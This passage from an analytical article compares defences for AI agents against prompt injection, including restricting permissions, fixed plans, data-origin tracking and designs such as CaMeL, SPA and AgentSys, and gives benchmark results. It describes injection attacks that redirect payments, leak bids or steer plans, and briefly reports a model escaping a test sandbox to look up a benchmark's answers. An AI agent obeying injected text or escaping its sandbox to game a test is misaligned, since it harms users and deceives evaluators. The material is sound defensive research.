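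At those rates, human approval would reduce the hypothetical end-to-end success rate from 1.6% to only about 1.4%, while auto mode would reduce it to about 0.18%. Anthropic sells auto mode, so it had an interest in this result, and neither figure is strong evidence of how the checks would perform against an attacker who has practised against them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a goal-only attack may consist of steps that look like office work, which both people and software would find harder to catch.

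The study is strong evidence against asking developers to approve one command after another, but weaker evidence against occasionally asking users to confirm something they understand, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain shop. People probably handle these requests better, particularly if ordinary software, not the agent, fills in the amount and recipient, since a hijacked agent can misstate them. Approval also requires someone to be present, and Meta concedes that it works poorly for agents that run in the background.

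### Choosing or changing the model

A company could use a weaker model to read strangers' text and keep the stronger one for other work. In the invented example, the old model's clumsiness protects the company about as well as the new model's resistance does. The weaker model would also be less likely to find a workaround through the shell.

But an attack that needs only one command, like the fake error reports in agentjacking, takes little competence. The weaker model may follow many more injections, and it will do worse work for the user. If the stronger model reads its summaries, an injection can pass through in them. Using the weaker model makes more sense if it has no tools, but then the lack of tools provides most of the protection, and the company might as well use a good model.

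A developer can instead try to remove only the skills that would do the most harm. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. Moonshot aimed to leave the model's general coding skills intact. It launched the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) by 4 November, for anyone to download.

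That seems to have worked in part. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. On a general test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. So the model stayed useful for coding but kept most of its hacking skill. Good programmers can work out a lot about breaking software from knowing how it works, and the same may be true of models.

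Even a partial cut in capabilities could matter for an open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government institutes found that the safeguards of the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. A model like that won't refuse, so its missing skills are an important limit on the damage, although anyone with the weights can train those skills back in.

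Anthropic withholds some competence at runtime. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This keeps the strongest model's skills away from suspicious work, but the weaker model may be easier to hijack, as it was in Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1. The company that deploys the agent therefore has to check whether the hijack rate multiplied by the level of dangerous competence has gone up or down.

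Neither approach helps much with the mail assistant. Stealing a bid requires only searching, reading and writing email, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the assistant useless. Withholding hacking skills helps mainly when the agent has a shell and could break into a neighboring system.

A company that relies on a robust model can keep all of the agent's capabilities. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. A member of Anthropic's team wrote that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe this but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious software package whose setup instructions look routine.

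Trajectory Labs found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, but an attacker could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar ones. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. The results are compatible because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger searched for one that worked.

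A robust model is worth paying for because it lowers the risk in every channel. But a company that relies on the model alone could suffer its largest possible loss if someone finds another attack that works on it. That may be acceptable if the largest loss is a few hundred dollars. If it is every customer's data, the company should also limit the agent's permissions.

### Three deployments

The choice differs from one capability to the next, even within a single agent. The table gives a reasonable starting point for three common deployments. Gating a capability means letting the agent use it only after a check, such as a person's approval or a fixed limit.

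| Deployment | Keep | Gate | Remove | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Reading mail, searching the user's files, writing drafts | Sending outside the company: the user sees the real recipient, text and attachments | Opening arbitrary web addresses, loading outside images, creating forwarding rules, editing its own standing instructions | It has to read strangers' text and private data, so the way out is the cheapest thing to restrict |
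| Shopping agent | Browsing shops, comparing products, filling a basket | Paying: the user confirms the seller, the total and the delivery address, and the card has a low limit | Access to mail and files, logins for unrelated sites, changing saved addresses or cards | Sellers and reviewers write what it reads, and the card limit caps what one attack can cost |
| Coding agent that handles public issue reports | Reading and editing code, running tests in a disposable container | Adding changes to the project: a person reviews them. Network access: approved package sources only | Publishing keys, production credentials, the developer's own files, unreviewed changes to instruction files or build settings | A shell can stand in for many missing tools, so the container must hold nothing worth stealing |

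The mail assistant can still do harm inside the company. A hijacked assistant could tell its user that a deadline has moved, and no restriction on sending would prevent that. Meta's rule doesn't cover false answers either. If the assistant can delete mail, the company should make sure someone can restore it.

The shopping agent resembles Meta's example of a travel assistant, which asks before it books anything and avoids web addresses it constructed itself. When asked to confirm a purchase, the user will notice a strange seller or an absurd price. The user is less likely to notice that an injected review has steered the agent to a slightly worse product at a plausible price, but that attack does the user little harm. If the agent bought for a company using a card with no practical limit, the same table entry would be far too lenient.

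In Meta's example, an internal coding agent keeps its access to production systems and can change them, so Meta filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it. That works for an agent that takes requests only from the company's own engineers. An agent that handles public issue reports has to read text from strangers, so it has to lose production access instead. A company that wants both should run two agents and have a person review anything that passes between them.

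The reviewer is probably the weakest part of that arrangement. If developers approve dangerous commands as readily as they did in Anthropic's study, they may also approve a harmful code change that looks fine. This is another reason to keep the publishing key away from the agent.

### After an upgrade

The company must repeat this decision whenever it upgrades the model, even if no permissions change. The new model may find attack routes that the old one missed, or complete attacks that the old one failed to finish. The company should recalculate the break-even condition with the new hijack rate, completion rate and loss, and review every permission it kept because the old model couldn't do much with it.

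Suppliers can change a deployment too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. A company that relied on its developers to approve the agent's actions would have needed to notice the change and decide whether to switch back. Going by Anthropic's figures, though, it may have been better off with the new default.

Kimi's score on Moonshot's exploit test more than doubled between two versions. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro solved 81% even after the cuts. K3 had already escaped from a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. A company that relies on a container to hold its coding agent should therefore retest the container before running the newer model in it.

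## Keeping untrusted text away from the planning

An agent that loses a permission can no longer do the work that needed it. Some researchers have instead built agents that keep their tools but decide how to use them before reading any untrusted text. Even a very capable planning model then gives an attacker little help, because the attacker's text never reaches it.

Suppose a user tells the mail assistant, "Pay the invoice in my inbox." This task requires all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, because the assistant must read a message from outside the company, see the company's accounts and move money.

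### Paying one invoice in three steps

In an ordinary agent, the model that chooses the next step has read the message, including any instruction in it to forward a contract. The safer designs split up the work:

1. **Fix the plan before reading.** A planning model gets the user's request and a list of tools, but no mail. It writes down the steps: find the newest message with an invoice, get the account number, amount and due date from it, and pay. Ordinary software carries out those steps and no others. The instruction to forward a contract can't add a step, because no model that chooses steps will read it.
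2. **Let a model without tools do the reading.** Another model reads the message and returns values of fixed types, here an account number, a sum of money and a date. The software rejects anything else, so a sentence can't pass as a sum of money. Even if the message completely hijacks this model, all it can do is return wrong values.
3. **Track where each value came from.** The software labels the account number as coming from an outside email and keeps that label on anything derived from it. Before paying, it checks a rule, for example that money may only go to accounts on the company's own supplier list. If the account isn't on the list, the software stops or asks the user.

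Without the third step, a hostile invoice could contain the attacker's account number, and the agent would pay the attacker while following its plan exactly.

These designs work especially well against goal-only injections, because the model that reads the attacker's text can't search, choose tools or recover from errors. The attacker has to guess what plan the user's request will produce and which false value would make that plan serve their goal, so they still need to do the preparation that a scripted attack requires.

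### CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the split between two models. A "privileged" model plans and has tools, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's results in named variables, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing their contents. For example, the privileged model can tell the software to display an email summary without reading it.

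Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this pattern and fixes a flaw in it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the flaw with a request to send Bob a document he asked for in a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to look up the address, so anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make it return a different one. The document would then go to the attacker, even though the planner never read the injection.

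In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values were derived from which. In one of Willison's examples, the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in the last email. The program fetches the email, calls the quarantined model to extract a value that must be formatted as an email address, and passes that value to the mail tool. Because the email came from outside, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted.

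Security policies then determine whether each tool call may go ahead. In the example, they always allow fetching mail but allow sending it only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user. The policies rely on labels that record where a value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they belong to data and not to the agent.

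According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each policy is a small Python function that inspects one tool call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. This works well for a rule like "pay only known suppliers", but less well for requirements about a whole run, such as eventually filing a receipt for every payment.

People also have to write these policies and keep them up to date, as the DeepMind researchers concede. Willison worries that users who get too many approval requests will say yes to everything, as most of the developers in Anthropic's study did. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt, which may include text pasted from elsewhere. An attacker may be able to manipulate the output. Side channels, such as how long a program takes to run, may leak information.

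### How much work CaMeL still completes

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Re-runs by other researchers support the claim about attacks but not the one about task performance.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, found that an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini solved 63.54% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while CaMeL solved 29.97%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the model choose its steps as it works, solved 59. Both papers promote competing systems, so their researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, and the SecureClaw team had to run it through an adapter. Still, two separate groups both found that CaMeL solved about 30% of ordinary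 tasks.

The number of tasks CaMeL can solve seems to depend heavily on the planning model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which used three of AgentDojo's four settings, CaMeL solved 26.3% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 52.6% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time with either. The planning model has to write a complete program before seeing any of the data, which is hard, and better models are better at it. In CaMeL, unlike in an ordinary agent, that extra skill mostly helps the user rather than the attacker.

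### Six design patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they run on the current kind of language model. They propose building agents that can do only certain tasks. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to get closer to this:

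| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees the results | Anything nobody prepared in advance | Nothing through the data, since the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before it reads any data | Choosing later steps in the light of earlier results | Change the contents of a planned call |
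| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a constrained answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split up by document | Get their own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads, and the planner handles only the names of the results | The planner's chance to look at what it passes on | Tamper with a result |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Cases the program didn't foresee | Tamper with a value in the program |
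| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Answers that take account of the user's wording | Act through the data that the answer draws on |

CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute". Map-reduce suits a different invoice task, such as sending all of this month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At most, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a fake one.

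For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which steps the agent takes or their order. They therefore expect a fixed plan to make the assistant only slightly less useful. That seems right for most office requests, but a fixed plan doesn't prevent an attack in one of their own examples, where the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender is requesting. The assistant can plan in advance to read the email, work out what the sender wants, search for it and reply. But the sender still decides what the assistant searches for, so an attacker could ask what the company plans to bid and get the answer without changing the plan.

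*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a defence as failing when an injection lets the attacker learn something about the user's data that no ordinary input to the same task would reveal. By that standard, the leaked bid may not count as a failure, because the user's request already let any sender ask for information. To prevent the leak, the company would need a rule about what information a reply may contain.

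### Checking actions and isolating what tools return

PlanGuard (Gong and Deng, 2026) checks an ordinary agent's actions against a separate plan. An isolated planner sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, and lists the actions the request should require. The agent then works as usual, but PlanGuard blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the details of the call differ from the plan, another model judges whether the difference is harmless, as it would be if a date were only in a different format.

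Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. It cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. The fixed rules alone also cut it to 0%, but they wrongly blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the judging model reduced those false alarms to about 1% and 3%.

The starting hijack rate of 72.8% is unrealistic because the researchers told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. That is a fair way to test PlanGuard, since it shows that the defence works even when the agent doesn't try to resist injections. The 0% is less impressive than it looks because InjecAgent's cases are short and its attacks generally call for a tool the user's task doesn't need, which is the easiest kind to block. A wrong account number in a legitimate payment would go to the judging model, which also reads the agent's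 own reasoning, and the injection may have shaped that reasoning. The researchers also didn't measure how many tasks the agent completes.

AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' system, lets the agent change its plan. The main agent hands each tool call to a worker agent with its own memory. The worker reads the raw output and returns only values in a format the main agent specified beforehand, and ordinary software checks the format. Further checks apply when a worker tries to call more tools.

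Attacks on AgentSys succeeded 2.19% of the time on AgentDojo with isolation alone, and 0.78% with the further checks. It solved 64.36% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the undefended agent's 63.54%. So it avoids CaMeL's loss of usefulness, but it can't offer the same guarantee, because the main agent still reads values from untrusted sources before choosing its next step.

Wen and colleagues also show why it helps to keep raw text out of the main agent's memory. In undefended four-step runs, injections that arrived in the first step succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. The model rereads an early injection before every later decision, and there are more steps left for it to affect.

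### The wrong payee

Fixing the plan and tracking the data protect against different things. For the invoice, the division looks roughly like this:

| What the hostile email attempts | Plan fixed before reading | Origins tracked as well |
|---|---|---|
| Add a step, such as forwarding a contract | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replace the payee's account number | Gets through | Blocked if the rules require a known account |
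| Inflate the amount | Gets through | Blocked only if a rule covers amounts |
| Steer a choice written into the plan, such as "if overdue, pay today" | Gets through | Blocked only if a rule covers that choice |
| Mislead the user in a summary | Gets through | Usually gets through |

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) measured the two protections separately. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save an invoice's details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the saved details include an attacker's account number, the payment can go to the attacker even if both plans are correct. SPA writes a complete plan for each request and checks it before any tool runs. It stores results with their security labels, and later planners receive only a description of each stored item.

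These are the results on AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4-nano as the model:

| | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Plan fixed and origins tracked | 29.0% | 0.0% |

Without tracking, four of 949 attacks still succeeded, all on the same banking task. Tracking stopped those four but lowered the share of work completed by 24 percentage points. About 53% of the runs with tracking never started, usually because the plan would have used outside data in a step that required trusted data, as paying an invoice does.

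The benchmark probably understates the value of tracking, even though the trade-off looks terrible, because its injections mostly try to trigger extra tool calls, which the fixed plan already prevents. A company that pays invoices also has to expect false account numbers, a fraud that requires no injected instruction and works on people too.

Much of the loss may also be avoidable, because SPA uses strict, general rules. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, or letting a specific check raise a value's level of trust. For the invoice, the software could compare the account number with the one on file for that supplier and allow the payment if they match. The email could then influence only which known supplier gets paid and how much. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that reviewers have to examine such exceptions most closely, because each one deliberately relaxes the guarantee.

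It also helps to give the planner the security policies. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a planner that took these policies into account completed more tasks and relied less on human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving them to the planner. Such a planner could include the supplier lookup from the start, instead of writing a plan that the software then rejects.

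Choices inside a plan are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, and a quarantined model identifies which branch fits. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The researchers call this "branch steering". In their tests, neither comparing the screen with the page's underlying code nor checking with a second model reliably stopped it.

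Cookie notices are useful to the attacker because nearly every browsing plan has a step for handling them. To steer a payment, the attacker would have to predict a plan written for one particular request and falsify several reports so that they agree.

### When outsiders' text reaches the planner

All of this fails if the planner reads untrusted text. In *PlanFlip*, Wang added hostile text to the material that planners consulted before they wrote their plans, and tested nine models in 3,479 runs. Most of the models changed their plans, and every later step then followed from the corrupted plan. The attack could work on systems that, like CaMeL, plan first, but that let the planner see retrieved documents or tool results. It doesn't apply to CaMeL itself, because CaMeL's planner reads only the user's request.

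Adding a critic to review the plan may not help. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, a critic running on the same model as the planner approved at least 95% of the plans made under attack, although up to 77% of their steps had changed. Some of that change may be ordinary variation, since a model seldom writes the same plan twice. But two judges running on other models found that the plans had moved away from the user's goal. Wang detected attacks much better by comparing the plan with one from a different model.

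Outsiders' text can reach a planner by several routes that are easy to overlook:

- **Tool descriptions.** Planners normally read them, and outside developers often write them. Girrens and Wang tested a version of SPA that hides the descriptions, but it solved only 14.1% of tasks without tracking, mostly because the software couldn't match the planned steps to real tools.
- **Stored results.** When later planners could read stored values, SPA solved 65.9% of tasks in a test with several requests in a row, up from 62.5%, and attack success rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. The attacks weren't designed for this route, so the small increase is weak evidence that it is safe.
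- **Later turns.** Brodt and colleagues point out that an injection can leave text in the conversation that takes effect only when the user next says something. A fixed plan for the current request doesn't prevent that if the next planner reads the whole conversation.

A company that buys an agent with a "secure planner" should therefore ask for a list of everything the planner reads, including what it reads after an error.

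### Whether useful agents can work from fixed plans

Critics say that fixed plans sacrifice the competence people are paying for. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even harmless surprises, such as a missing software component, can break a plan written in advance. An agent looking for a bug can't know beforehand which files it will have to read or change. The paper also points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so the benchmark makes rigid systems look more useful than they are.

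*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 60 tasks. All of them require replanning, and each contains at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness.

That is good evidence that fixed plans fail on such tasks, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers chose only tasks of that kind. Defences without fixed plans also did badly. Some filters removed the helpful instructions along with the hostile ones, and agents using them completed almost no tasks.

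The six AgentDojo tasks are also evidence against the critics, because the inability to replan probably accounts for only a small part of the performance lost on routine office tasks. If an agent with a fixed plan failed all six and did everything else as well as before, it would lose about 6 percentage points. CaMeL lost about 34 in Wen and colleagues' re-run, so most of that loss must have other causes, such as faulty programs from a weak planner or rules that blocked legitimate work. SPA's results support this, since tracking alone lowered its score by 24 points.

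Defenders of fixed plans argue that many tasks need less freedom than they seem to. Operating a screen ought to be close to the worst case, because an ordinary agent looks at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write out the likely surprises in advance, which took about 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan, against 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. They left out data policies, so their results show the cost of the fixed plan by itself:

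| Model operating the screen | Tasks it solved without the defence | Solved with a fixed plan, one try | Solved with a fixed plan, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, a small open model | 60 of 339 | 51 of 339 | 77 of 339 (three tries) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 of those 109 | 62 of those 109 (five tries) |

The undefended counts are calculated from the published percentages. The small model lost few of its successes, presumably because a stronger model now planned for it. Claude lost almost three-quarters of its successes with one try and 43% with five. The figures for several tries assume that someone can tell which try worked. That may be realistic for formatting a document, but if the agent pays the wrong account on the first try, a correct second try doesn't recover the money.

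These measurements support the defenders on routine work with clear tools, and the critics on debugging, open-ended browsing and other tasks where the agent has to find out what the job is. Fixed plans will probably suit more tasks as planners improve. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the choice of planner mattered far more than the choice of model operating the screen.

Xiang and colleagues propose keeping these designs but letting the agent change its plan. A model approves each change, but it sees only a narrow, structured description of the change and never the stranger's text. They give no test results. AgentSys, which similarly restricts what comes back from each tool, suggests that this approach could keep most of the agent's usefulness if the company accepts a small remaining risk.

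A company can use fixed plans for some requests and let an agent replan for others. It can review a month of requests to its assistant and mark those whose steps an employee could have written down before opening any message. "Pay the invoice in my inbox" is one such request, and an agent with a fixed plan can keep the power to pay it. The other requests can go to an agent that replans freely but can't move money or send anything outside the company.

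The software that sorts the requests must decide from the user's words alone. Otherwise, the text of a hostile email could cause the software to send that email to the agent with more freedom. If the invoice turns out to be a link to a supplier's website that requires a login, the agent that can pay should stop and tell the user, who can then decide whether to visit the site.
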